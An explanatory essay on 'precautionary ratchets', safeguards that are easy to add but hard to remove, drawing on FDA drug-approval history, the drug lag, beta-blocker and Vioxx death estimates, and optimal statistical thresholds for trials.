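# Precautionary ratchets: the costs of safeguards that are never removed

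## What is a precautionary ratchet, and why would safeguards only accumulate?

A precautionary ratchet is a rule or institution under which people can tighten safeguards on weak evidence but can loosen them only on very strong evidence, or not at all. The name comes from the mechanical ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way. A safeguard is any rule, check, limit or procedure meant to prevent harm, such as a clinical trial, a dose limit for radiation workers, a permit that a foreman signs before anyone climbs a ladder, or a test that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer runs before releasing a model.

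Critics of such systems argue that safeguards impose burdens nobody records, and that a system unable to drop any safeguard will end up bearing those burdens for very little protection. Defenders reply that some harms are permanent, and that people who are impatient or want to save money already push hard to remove safeguards, so one that is easy to remove will be gone when it is needed. This disagreement matters only if safeguards do tend to accumulate. There are several reasons to expect that they would, but the evidence for these reasons is uneven.

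### Two ways to be wrong

A primary school has an old wooden climbing frame, and the head teacher can leave it open or fence it off. If she leaves it open and a beam is rotten, a child may break an arm. That is a missed hazard, the error of allowing something that turns out to be harmful or useless. If she fences it off and the beams are sound, the children lose their climbing frame with no gain in safety. That is a needless restriction, the error of blocking or burdening something that turns out to be safe and useful.

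A better inspection could reduce both missed hazards and needless restrictions. But once a regulator has the best inspection she can afford, more caution means fewer missed hazards and more needless restrictions. Eliminating either error would mean accepting an intolerable amount of the other. *Goat Glands versus Polio Vaccine*, the Knee Regulatory Research Center's essay on occupational licensing, says that a regulator who wants never to block anything useful would have to prohibit nothing.

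The names for these two errors differ between fields. In writing on drug regulation, a missed hazard is usually called a "Type I error" and a needless restriction a "Type II error". Statisticians use Type I for a false positive and Type II for a false negative, so the drug usage fits if the positive finding is "this medicine works and is safe". Writers on environmental precaution tend to ask instead whether a substance is dangerous, so for them passing a dangerous substance as safe is a false negative, which makes it a Type II error.

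Even specialists mix up the labels "Type I" and "Type II". Henry Miller, a former official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote in 2000 that the agency avoids Type I errors whatever the consequences. Cohrssen and Miller (2016), *The FDA's Dr. Nos*, makes the same complaint, but its subtitle attributes the harm to the agency's "fear of Type II errors".

### A strict rule can still ease

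A safeguard can be strict without being a ratchet. Suppose the head teacher keeps the fence up until an engineer has certified every beam. That rule is demanding, perhaps too demanding, but everyone knows what would bring the fence down, so it is not a ratchet. If no certificate would bring the fence down, the school has a ratchet, even if the fence is low and the rule looks mild.

International trade law offers an example of precaution that can be reversed. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government may restrict a product provisionally while the science is insufficient, but it must then look for the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable period. Majone (2002), in *What Price Safety?*, a critique of European policy, observed that the European Commission preferred to treat a measure as provisional for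 as long as scientists need to reach sufficient certainty, with no fixed time limit. That could take a very long time, because some questions in toxicology are slow to settle.

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, from the 1992 UN conference in Rio de Janeiro, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It covers when to adopt a precaution but not when to remove it. One can accept all of it and still insist that every precaution come with an exit criterion, a condition stated at adoption under which officials will loosen or remove it. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* comes close to this position by recommending repeated assessment, so that uncertainty shrinks step by step.

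Majone's main case shows how a chance to remove a safeguard can be lost. In 1985 the European Community prohibited growth hormones in livestock farming. Its own legislation had called for a scientific report, and the experts found that the hormones would do no significant harm if farmers used them according to good veterinary practice. When the Commission began to reconsider the ban, the European Parliament and the Community's economic and social advisory body objected strongly, and the Commission cancelled the experts' further meetings. The official justification then changed from health to the interests of consumers in general, which the Advocate General at the European Court of Justice said needed no scientific support.

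Majone is describing a policy he opposes, and consumers may well have had their own reasons for refusing hormone-treated beef. Still, the sequence is what we would expect of a ratchet, because the safeguard stayed in place after new evidence undermined the original reason for it.

### What it costs to keep a safeguard

The costs of a safeguard that matter most to the argument about ratchets generally do not appear in a budget, unlike an inspector's wages or the price of a fence.

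- **Delay:** useful things arrive later, and in medicine some patients die in the meantime (the "drug lag" of the next section).
- **Attention:** staff and money spent on a doubtful risk are unavailable for a known one, a complaint that writers at the Hoover Institution have pressed against the precautionary principle in public health.
- **Riskier substitutes:** people who cannot use one thing use another, and the OECD asks whether avoiding nuclear power is still the precautionary choice now that the dangers of climate change are clear.
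- **Lost learning:** nobody finds out how the forbidden thing would have performed.
- **Lost credibility:** people who have obeyed many pointless rules may stop taking the necessary ones seriously.

None of this proves that a given safeguard isn't worth keeping. Removing one has hidden downsides too, since the accidents it prevented don't appear in any budget either. The problem with a ratchet is that nobody ever reassesses whether the safeguard is worth keeping.

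### Officials answer for the victims people can see

Suppose a drug reviewer approves a medicine and it kills a child. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay on a website critical of the agency, describes how reporters interview the grieving parents, and how the company and the officials who approved the drug are blamed. If the reviewer instead holds back a medicine that would have saved the child, the parents probably never hear of it. The Cato Institute's *Health Care Regulation* adds that the medicine may not exist, because the expense of getting it approved deterred any company from developing it. Whether the medicine was held back or never developed, the disease appears to be the cause of death.

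So the public can punish officials for missed hazards but has almost no means of punishing them for needless restrictions. Even a reviewer who understood the statistics perfectly and had no special taste for caution would lean towards delay if she wanted to keep her job. The essay on the FDA's incentives concedes one exception, the AIDS patients who organised and protested over drugs that the agency was withholding. This exception fits the theory rather well, because these victims of delay knew who they were and what they were waiting for.

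The standard illustration comes from Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s he led the team reviewing human insulin made with recombinant DNA, then a new technology. According to his 2000 account, the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data showed the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

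Later tellings for the Cato Institute and the Pacific Research Institute word the supervisor's remark differently ("we'll be toast"), and the Pacific Research Institute piece includes the ending. The supervisor went on vacation a month later, Miller took the file to the division director, and the director signed. The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982 after five months, compared with an average of 30.5 months.

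This evidence is one man's recollection of a delay of about a month. It is still useful because it isolates the motive, since the supervisor had no doubts about the drug and worried only about how a fast approval would look. But the director, who worked for the same agency and presumably faced much the same blame, approved the drug in about a sixth of the usual time. Blame asymmetry seems to be a steady pressure that other pressures can overcome. Even the FDA's critics credit the reforms of the 1990s, especially the fees that companies began to pay for reviews, with reducing the number of good drugs the agency held back.

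### Disasters bring rules, and quiet years do not bring repeals

The same imbalance makes safeguards accumulate over time. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a toxic solvent, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress gave the FDA the power to review new drugs before they went on sale. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

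The second of these laws is odder, because it required a test of effectiveness, and thalidomide's problem was not that it failed to work. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959 and had proposed the test in 1961, against opposition that included his own party. His bill passed because of the thalidomide disaster. After a disaster, legislators can pass whatever proposals happen to be ready, including some that would not have prevented it.

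Tightening safeguards after an accident is often sensible. The deaths of 1937 showed that a company could sell a medicine without testing it for toxicity, and a legislature that learned nothing from them would have been negligent. But no event pushes for loosening safeguards with similar force. A decade without accidents could mean that the safeguard works or that there was never any danger, and we cannot tell which from the accident record alone. Accident-free years also don't prompt hearings. An official who proposes repeal during such a decade takes on personal responsibility for the next accident, whatever its cause, and can offer only a small saving to a large number of people who will not notice it.

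This argument rests mainly on incentives, with some historical support. Establishing it properly would require counting the safeguards adopted and repealed over a long period and comparing those counts with changes in the underlying risks. If the argument is right, governments still repeal some safeguards, but less often than the evidence warrants.

### A safeguard can block the evidence against itself

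While the climbing frame is open, every playtime is a small test of its beams. Once the fence is up, the tests end, so the head teacher's opinion of the frame stays the same. She will probably find out if she was wrong to leave it open, but she may never find out if she was wrong to close it.

The essay on the FDA's incentives applies this to medicines. A bad drug on the market causes injuries, complaints, lawsuits and eventually a medical review, so the error tends to correct itself, but keeping a good drug off the market produces no signal that anything went wrong. The essay concludes that regulators should be especially vigilant against withholding good drugs because they are least likely to discover that mistake.

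Safeguards can accumulate through a selection effect, even without self-interested officials. Suppose a fair regulator makes a hundred decisions, and wrongly permits things as often as she wrongly forbids them. As people use the permitted items, they gradually discover which ones are harmful, and she bans those. The wrongly forbidden items stay forbidden because nobody uses them and learns that they are safe. After twenty years, nearly all her remaining mistakes are needless restrictions.

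The strength of this contrast depends on what else she can learn from. Another country may permit what she forbids, and she can also allow a small trial or open the frame to one class under supervision. The contrast also fails when the harm from a missed hazard is slow, scattered or permanent. If a chemical causes cancer after thirty years, the link is hard to notice, and an extinct species does not come back. Waiting for experience to correct the error is a poor plan for harms like these, which is a large part of the case for making some safeguards hard to remove.

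Regulators have to extrapolate when they lack direct experience, and Majone found that this is another reason safeguards tighten. When the science does not settle which assumption is right, many advocates of precaution say to choose the safer one, but there is nearly always an even safer one. A toxicologist who tests a substance on the most sensitive species could have used the most sensitive strain of that species, or the most sensitive animal within the strain. Majone saw no consistent place to stop short of zero exposure. A committee that follows this advice can therefore tighten a limit at review after review without learning anything new about the substance.

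### People overlook solutions that take something away

Even a head teacher who feared nobody's reaction might not think of removing the fence. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (*Nature*, 2021), Adams, Converse and colleagues reported that people who want to improve something look by default for things to add.

Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* describes how researchers first tested 1,585 participants across eight puzzles that people could solve by adding or removing things. In one, participants had to make a symmetrical pattern on a grid of coloured squares. Of the 94 people who completed it, 73 added squares, 18 removed them and 3 rearranged the existing ones.

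That could be a preference for adding, so the researchers tested whether people had thought of subtracting. They offered 197 passers-by on a university quad a dollar to steady a Lego roof that rested on a single block at one corner. Each added piece cost ten cents. The cheapest solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit on the wide pillar beneath. Of the 98 people who were not told that removing pieces was free, 40 did this (41%), compared with 60 of the 99 who were told (61%). The payments were identical in both groups, so the reminder seems to have prompted people to think of removing the block. It may also have settled a doubt about whether removal carried a charge. In further experiments, people subtracted more after practice and less when they had other information to keep track of.

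Later work supports the finding in a weaker form. A 2022 replication by Fillon and colleagues collected 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. It is listed as successful in FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in an atlas of replications. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, got mixed results from 58 adults and 58 children. Adults showed no preference for adding or subtracting on neutral grid patterns, and Swedish adults subtracted more than Americans on some tasks. Children of nine and ten added more than adults did. The differences between countries are only suggestive because the samples were so small.

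Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, criticised the original materials. The instructions regularly put "add" before "subtract", never the reverse. The figurine stood at the front of the Lego tower, away from the block that people needed to remove. The grids started 63% white, which left more room to add colour than to remove it. Fischer and colleagues still called the accumulated evidence for a preference for adding "intriguing".

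The most informative test is *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026), whose hypotheses were registered in advance. Across a grid puzzle and a text-editing task, 588 people chose addition 57% of the time, and in a follow-up 751 people chose it 54% of the time. When subtraction was more efficient, the share fell below half in all four experiments that varied efficiency, ranging from 29% to just under 50%. The researchers had to discard many unusable answers, more than half of them in the first grid experiment. On the same tasks, two older OpenAI language models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, added in 71% and 96% of their answers, which might concern anyone who drafts procedures with such a model's help.

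People lean modestly towards adding, and less so when removal is clearly cheaper. That is far from enough to explain why laws accumulate. Adams and colleagues offered red tape only as a possible consequence, and Hal Arkes, a decision researcher outside the project, gave Science News the more political explanation that adding people and money makes friends while cutting them makes enemies. An official who faces an organised campaign for repeal has certainly thought of repeal. Failing to think of removal probably matters more for the checklists and forms that nobody campaigns about, and research on workplaces bears on those more directly.

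### Upward drift without any bias

Under a one-way rule, safeguards would accumulate even if every reviewer were honest, competent, indifferent to blame and in favour of removing safeguards. A small model, devised for this report and not based on data, illustrates why.

Suppose there is a right level of protection that never changes. At each review, experts estimate that level. Their estimates are correct on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ (roughly the typical size of an error). The institution adopts the first estimate, then raises the level whenever a new estimate is higher and ignores any that is lower.

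The level in force is then always the highest estimate so far. Although each estimate is unbiased, the highest of several is too high on average, because it is more likely to come from a review that erred upwards. For two reviews, the average excess is σ divided by the square root of π, or 0.56σ. The table compares this approach with averaging all the reviews.

| Reviews so far | Average excess if the level may only rise | Average excess if the institution averages its reviews | Typical miss of that average | Average number of increases under the one-way rule |
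|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00σ | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0 | 0.71σ | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0 | 0.32σ | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0 | 0.10σ | 4.2 |

If the right height for a balcony railing is 100 centimetres and reviews typically miss it by 5, the one-way rule will on average require nearly 108 centimetres after ten reviews and about 112.5 after a hundred. Averaging the hundred reviews would typically give a height within half a centimetre of the right one. Even with the crude policy of adopting each new review's recommendation, the required height would not drift, though it would jump about.

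The last column shows why the drift is hard to notice from inside. In a hundred reviews the level rises only about four times, each time on a competent, sincere recommendation. Someone auditing those increases one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, because the fault lies in the other ninety-odd reviews, whose findings could not affect the level.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. If successive reviews rely on the same data, their errors will be similar and the level will drift less. If the institution loosens safeguards on very strong evidence, such as an estimate far below the current level, the excess will stop growing once it reaches a ceiling. Reviewers who fear blame would push the level higher than the table shows. The model also counts anything above the right level as error. People who worry more about missing a hazard than about imposing a needless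 restriction may reasonably want a margin above the best estimate. How large that margin should be is a separate question, but this reason for having one does not justify widening it just because the committee has met again.

The most important assumption is that the right level of protection stays constant. If the danger grows, protection should grow with it, so a rising level of protection is not a sign of a ratchet. For example, a village street needs more crossings if its traffic doubles. The ratchet becomes visible when a bypass opens, the traffic leaves, and the council has no procedure for removing crossings.

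## What does caution in drug approval cost in lives?

Critics of needless restriction have tried hardest to count its victims in medicine, where too much caution and too little can both kill. In principle one can compare the deaths from each, but every count depends on guesses about what would have happened under a different rule, and people repeat the totals far more often than the guesses.

### The 1962 efficacy requirement

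Between 1938 and 1962, an American company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe. Henninger, a journalist who wrote the Wall Street Journal's editorials on drug regulation in the 1980s, writes in the encyclopedia article *Drug Lag* that the agency had sixty days to object. If it didn't, the company could start selling the drug.

Under the law that Congress passed after thalidomide, a company now needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, and had to present "substantial evidence" from well-controlled investigations that the drug did what the company claimed. The FDA took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two successful trials. The law also gave the agency authority over how companies ran those trials.

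Reviews then became much slower. Before 1962 the average application took seven months, according to *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (Tabarrok 2000). By 1979 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, put the average at 34 months, although the law allowed the FDA six.

### The drug lag

By the late 1960s, new medicines were reaching patients in other countries before they reached Americans. Critics called this the drug lag, the delay between when a useful drug could be available and when regulators allow it. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, documented it in the most detail. His *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979) compared the United States with Britain in nine areas of medicine from January 1962 to March 1979. Three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the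 United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many arrived first in Britain as in the United States. The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania and the 51st to approve rifampin for tuberculosis. From 1963 to 1973, the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure.

The FDA's caution sometimes also prevented research that could have tested whether that caution was justified. In 1969, by Wardell's account, an FDA reviewer stopped the drug company Squibb from running a controlled trial of whether aspirin prevents second heart attacks. The agency kept asking for more data and animal studies, and Squibb gave up. Five years later, the National Institutes of Health began a $16 million publicly funded study of the same question.

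A shorter list of drugs is a loss only if the missing drugs were good ones. Wardell admitted that the newer British antidepressants were not clearly more effective, though he thought some were much safer in overdose. He also considered the efficacy requirement itself reasonable. He objected to how officials interpreted it and to the constant pressure on them to be strict, so his evidence does not support returning to the 1938 law.

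Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the broader case against the 1962 law. In a 1974 study, he found that companies had introduced an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and only 16 a year in the decade after. He put the cost to consumers at $350–450 million and the benefits at about $100 million. He found little sign that the share of useless drugs among new ones had fallen, as it should have if the law had mainly kept out useless drugs.

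Gieringer (1985) criticizes the FDA in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* but describes the weaknesses of Peltzman's study fairly. The fall in new drugs began some months before the 1962 law took effect, and other countries saw a similar fall. Companies may have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman also measured a drug's value by its sales, which is a poor guide because the industry once made fortunes from worthless patent medicines. Steven Wiggins later used data from the 1970s alone and still attributed a 60% reduction in new drugs to regulation. The law probably reduced the supply of new medicines, but by less than the drop from 43 to 16 suggests.

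Gieringer then counted deaths instead of dollars. He used injuries from new drugs in countries with looser rules to estimate the harm that strict American rules had prevented. For the deaths caused by delayed approval, he estimated how much of the fall in American death rates was due to new drugs and assumed that a delay postpones all of that benefit. He concluded that, per decade, the strict rules prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties and caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths. The second range is wide because nobody had measured how much drugs contributed to the fall in deaths, so for most diseases he relied on his own best guess after reading the statistics and talking to medical experts.

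### Counting the beta-blocker deaths

The most famous estimate concerns beta-blockers, drugs that reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart. Doctors give them to people who have had a heart attack to lower their risk of dying from another. The estimate uses the simplest form of the method Gieringer used. If a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, each year of delay results in 1,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented.

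There are two common estimates of how many lives beta-blockers could save. Wardell estimated that practolol, a beta-blocker sold in Britain, would save at least 10,000 Americans a year if it were available and "used optimally". In a 2018 column for The Daily Signal, the economist Walter Williams wrote that when the FDA approved the first such drug in 1981, it boasted that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. He concluded that as many as 100,000 people had died waiting, which implies a delay of about six years.

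The length of the delay depends on when a reasonable regulator could have approved the drug. Henninger says that beta-blockers were available in Europe in 1967 but not in the United States until 1976, which would make the delay nine years. But Tabarrok reports that the FDA approved one beta-blocker, propranolol, in 1968 and delayed approval for other uses. By his dates, the FDA did not approve propranolol for high blood pressure and angina until 1978, and the 1981 decision concerned timolol, for preventing second heart attacks. Only the timolol delay matters for the count of deaths, and it cannot start in 1967 unless someone had shown by then that beta-blockers prevented deaths after a heart attack.

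Tabarrok dates the first clinical evidence to 1974. In September 1975, the *British Medical Journal* published *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol*, a trial in which 3,038 patients recovering from heart attacks received practolol or a placebo. The trial found that practolol improved prognosis, a result that probably applied to other beta-blockers too. So the critics are right that relevant evidence existed about six years before the FDA acted.

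But the same trial complicates their case. The researchers had planned to enrol 4,000 patients and treat them for at least a year, but stopped early because practolol was causing serious reactions in the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen. An American regulator reading the results in late 1975 could have approved a drug with known serious toxicity, or approved a different beta-blocker based on practolol's results. Wardell would have taken the first option, arguing that heart patients would gladly accept a small and controllable risk. He may have been right about the patients, but approval was not an obvious decision, and an official could have withheld it for reasons other than timidity.

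A bigger problem, evident from Tabarrok's own article, is that some of the patients in the count could have had a beta-blocker anyway. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for any other, and they often do. Propranolol had been sold in the United States since 1968, so a cardiologist who found the 1975 trial convincing could have prescribed it to heart-attack patients right away. The lack of approval for that use still mattered, because the FDA restricted companies from promoting unapproved uses and some doctors will not prescribe without official backing.

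Doctors also take up new treatments slowly, which moves many of the deaths caused by a delay to the years after approval without reducing the total. Suppose use of a drug climbs steadily for ten years until it saves 10,000 lives a year, and approval comes five years late. During the wait, only 12,500 people die for want of the drug, since few doctors would have been using it yet. But the whole climb then starts five years late, and by the time it is complete the delay has caused 50,000 deaths, the same as five years multiplied by 10,000 lives a year. The total is lower if use levels off below the optimum that Wardell assumed, or if a better drug comes along before the climb is over.

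The table shows how much the answer varies. The last two rows are illustrations. They allow a year after the 1975 trial for an application and its review, and their shares of patients are assumed, not measured.

| Assumptions | Lives saved a year | Years of delay | Deaths from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA's highest figure, with the delay implied in The Daily Signal | 17,000 | about 6 | about 100,000 |
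| Henninger's dates, 1967 to 1976 | 10,000 | 9 | 90,000 |
| First evidence to approval, 1974 to 1981 | 10,000 | 7 | 70,000 |
| 1976 to 1981, half of suitable patients treated | 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 |
| The same, but half of those patients get propranolol anyway | 2,500 | 5 | 12,500 |

Tabarrok's own wording, "probably tens of thousands", still fits the results under most of these changes. Reaching 100,000 requires the highest estimate of benefit, almost immediate approval and no off-label use. All five rows also rest on the assumption that the FDA caused the entire delay. The agency did hold up beta-blockers because of tumours in animals, but it could not approve a drug before a company applied, and the companies may have caused some of the delay.

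### The invisible graveyard

Critics say that people like these heart patients lie in an "invisible graveyard". The phrase goes back at least to August 2015, when Tabarrok, an economics professor at George Mason University, used it on his blog and in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay for FEE, a free-market foundation. He meant it for patients who die for want of a good drug that the agency has kept off the market, and whom nobody counts among its victims. By 2018 Williams was using the phrase as an established term. Tabarrok may not have coined it, and the idea is older, since Milton Friedman made the same complaint about anonymous victims in 1980.

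Deaths caused by slow drug approval are hard to count because nobody can name the victims, and errors in the estimates are hard to catch. Henninger repeats an estimate, originally Wardell's, that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from more dangerous sedatives because the FDA did not approve the sleeping pill nitrazepam until 1971, five years after Britain. Yet in 1979 Wardell listed nitrazepam among the drugs still missing from the American market. The estimate may be sound for the years it covered, but the delay did not end in 1971.

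### When reviews got faster

Speeding up the FDA and measuring the effects would be a better test than any of these reconstructions. Congress did roughly that in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began paying fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA promised to decide on most applications within six to ten months.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that the faster reviews gained companies and consumers together $18–31 billion, equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at about 56,000 life-years, even on the extreme assumption that faster review caused all the harm from drugs submitted under the first two user-fee acts and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Their 2008 journal version lowered the bottom of the range to $14 billion but still found that the gain exceeded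 the loss.

The life-years gained were calculated by dividing the economic gain by $100,000 per year of life, not by counting patients who lived longer. Of that gain, $11–13 billion went to the drug companies as profits, which may pay for future cures but are not themselves years of life. Dividing only the consumers' share, $5–19 billion, by the same $100,000 gives 50,000 to 190,000 life-years. The lower end of that range is slightly below the 56,000 life-years lost.

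The estimate of harm has a worse problem, most clearly in the case of Vioxx, an arthritis drug. Merck launched it in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. In the 2008 version of their study, Philipson and his co-authors attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, using a database of reports that patients, doctors and manufacturers send to the FDA when they suspect a drug has hurt someone. Most people never send such a report, particularly about something as common as a heart attack in an older patient. The FDA warns researchers not to use the database to estimate how often a harm occurs.

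In a 2005 study in *The Lancet*, David Graham and colleagues used a sounder method. They compared Californian patients who took Vioxx with patients of the same health organisation who took other anti-inflammatory painkillers, then scaled the difference up to national prescriptions. They estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks. If 44% of those were fatal, as the usual death rate suggests, Vioxx killed between 38,720 and 61,600 Americans. At 16.2 years of life lost per death, the user-fee study's figure, that is 627,000 to 998,000 life-years. The lowest estimate of the harm from this one drug is about twice the highest estimate of the gain from faster review of every drug. In money, counting this harm turns a gain of $14–31 billion into a loss of between $1 billion and $201 billion.

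Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model. That is true, but it is equally true of the lives in the invisible graveyard, and Graham at least had a comparison group. A stronger objection is that nobody has shown that a slower FDA would have refused Vioxx. If it would have approved the drug a year later, the user fees are responsible for only about one of the five years of sales.

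So whether the fees did more good than harm depends on how much of the Vioxx harm was due to faster review. Using the user-fee study's figures for the gain, the fees did more good than harm if faster review caused less than about 18% of the Vioxx harm, and more harm than good if it caused more than about 49%. Between those figures, the answer depends on which estimates are used. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and colleagues have argued that the fees make harmful approvals more likely, because an agency that misses its deadlines may lose the money. If they are right, faster review caused some of the Vioxx harm, but the evidence does not show how much.

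Vioxx also weakens an older argument for loosening the rules. In Tabarrok's comparison, about 3% of approved drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons in the United States and Spain, and 4% in Britain, so American strictness seemed to add little safety. But some withdrawn drugs do far more harm than others, so a country with a normal withdrawal rate can still suffer a catastrophe if one of them was a bestseller. Gieringer's estimate that American strictness prevented at most 10,000 casualties a decade came from a period without a drug like Vioxx. A stricter agency would have prevented roughly four to six times as many deaths in about five years by keeping out Vioxx alone.

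An earlier case links the harm more directly to a reform that critics had wanted. In 1982 the FDA approved the arthritis drug Oraflex on its new fast track, relying partly on foreign data that it had previously refused to consider. Gieringer records that the manufacturer had to withdraw the drug after it proved toxic to 61 British and 11 American patients. Some patients said that nothing else had helped them as much. A country that approves drugs later can learn from injuries elsewhere, but this benefit of the drug lag disappears when all countries approve at once. Willman (2000) reported in a Los Angeles Times investigation that the faster approvals of the 1990s had given Americans more remedies, some of which were proving lethal.

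### How strict should the test be?

Caution involves how much evidence the agency demands as well as how quickly it acts. A drug for a fatal cancer has usually faced the same statistical test as a drug for a mild complaint. Patients on a useless drug sometimes do well by luck, so by convention a trial must limit the chance that a useless drug passes to 2.5%. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked what threshold would do the least total harm for each disease.

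They began by scoring the harm each error does per patient, from 0 for full health to 1 for death. The score for approving a useless drug is the average harm from medical side effects, which they put at 0.07. The score for rejecting a useful drug is the severity of the disease, which they calculated from American data on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They multiplied both scores by the number of patients, then added the harm from the trial, including the delay to everyone else while researchers recruit more participants. They assumed that a new drug is as likely to work as not, and searched for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm.

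The best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, more than eleven times the standard 2.5%. It was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The best threshold was looser than the standard for 20 of the 25 diseases examined and stricter for the other five.

A simplified example shows where such numbers come from. With a 2.5% threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, and if the trial is large enough, a useful drug has an 80% chance. If 100 useless and 100 useful drugs each went through such a trial, on average 2.5 useless ones would pass (missed hazards) and 20 useful ones would fail (needless restrictions). Loosening the threshold without changing the trial would increase missed hazards and reduce needless restrictions.

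The trial's result is a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 0 for a useless drug and on 2.80 for a useful one, and the drug passes if its score exceeds a cut-off, λ. At the best cut-off, a tiny change in λ does as much harm through one error as it prevents through the other. If C₁ is the cost of a missed hazard and C₂ the cost of a needless restriction, this happens when

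C₁ / C₂ = exp(2.80λ − 2.80² / 2).

The conventional 2.5% threshold corresponds to λ = 1.96, which makes the ratio about 4.8. It is therefore the best threshold for this trial only if approving a useless drug is nearly five times as bad as rejecting a useful one. If the two errors are equally bad, λ falls to 1.40 and the best threshold is about 8%.

| How bad a missed hazard is, compared with a needless restriction | Best threshold | Useless drugs approved, per 100 | Useful drugs rejected, per 100 |
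|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 times as bad | 2.5% | 2.5 | 20 |
| Equally bad | 8% | 8 | 8 |
| One tenth as bad | 28% | 28 | 1 |

The last row is close to the pancreatic cancer result, since 0.07 is about a tenth of 0.71. The prostate cancer result is more surprising. By these figures, a missed hazard is only about 1.4 times as bad as a needless restriction, which in this trial would justify a threshold of about 6%, looser than the standard. Montazerhodjat and Lo got 1.2% because their ideal prostate trial has 2,414 patients in each group instead of about 1,000, so it can be strict and still miss few useful drugs. Their prostate cancer result is therefore mainly an argument for larger trials of drugs that millions of people will take.

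The pancreatic figure in effect assumes that a useful drug is a cure, because the model sets the harm of rejecting one equal to the full severity of the disease. Few cancer drugs are cures. If a useful drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, rejecting it would be about as bad as approving a useless drug, and the best threshold in the simplified example would drop to 8%. If it removed only 2%, the conventional 2.5% would be about right. The model also assumes that every useless drug has harmful side effects. Many do not, and accounting for this would raise the best threshold.

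Tabarrok thinks the model understates the harm done by caution. In his essay for FEE, he argues that expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs at all, which seems right. He also repeats the argument that mistaken approvals come to light while mistaken rejections do not. That argument is stronger for drugs that injure people than for drugs that do nothing, since patients with pancreatic cancer who die on a useless drug look much like patients who die without one.

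A loose threshold would also change which drugs companies submit. If more than a quarter of useless drugs could pass, it would become worthwhile to test drugs that are unlikely to work, and the assumption that half of all candidates work would no longer hold. If only one in ten worked, about 72% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed at a threshold of 27.9% would be useless, and the best threshold in the simplified example would fall to about 9%.

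That is still well above 2.5%, and the usual practice was stricter than a single trial at 2.5%, because the FDA read the 1962 law as requiring success in two independent trials. A useless drug has one chance in 1,600 of passing both. A useful drug with an 80% chance of passing each trial fails at least one of them 36% of the time. Even after these corrections, there is a case for a looser test for deadly diseases with no treatment, though the optimum is probably not near 28%.

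### Is the FDA a ratchet?

A slow agency is a ratchet only if it never speeds up, and the FDA clearly has sped up. After Congress held hearings on the drug lag in 1979, the agency created its fast track, and reforms over the next few years cut approval times for important drugs by as much as 40%. It approved the AIDS drug AZT in record time even though AZT was highly toxic. The user fees followed, along with programmes that let companies rely on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Sharfstein (2017), a former deputy head of the agency, called it the world's gold standard for drug approval and praised its reviews as thorough and fast.

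The standard of evidence changed less. Montazerhodjat and Lo noted in 2015 that the published descriptions of the faster programmes mentioned no change in the statistical threshold and no adjustment for how deadly a disease is. Officials made exceptions in individual cases. In the 1970s a single trial, run by fourteen clinics, found that a new drug cut the death rate from a form of encephalitis from 70% to under 30%. A second trial would have meant giving a placebo to patients whom doctors already knew how to save. According to Wardell, the FDA first decided to accept the one trial in place of two if three investigators within it had significant results, and then ignored that condition when the trial proved too small to meet it.

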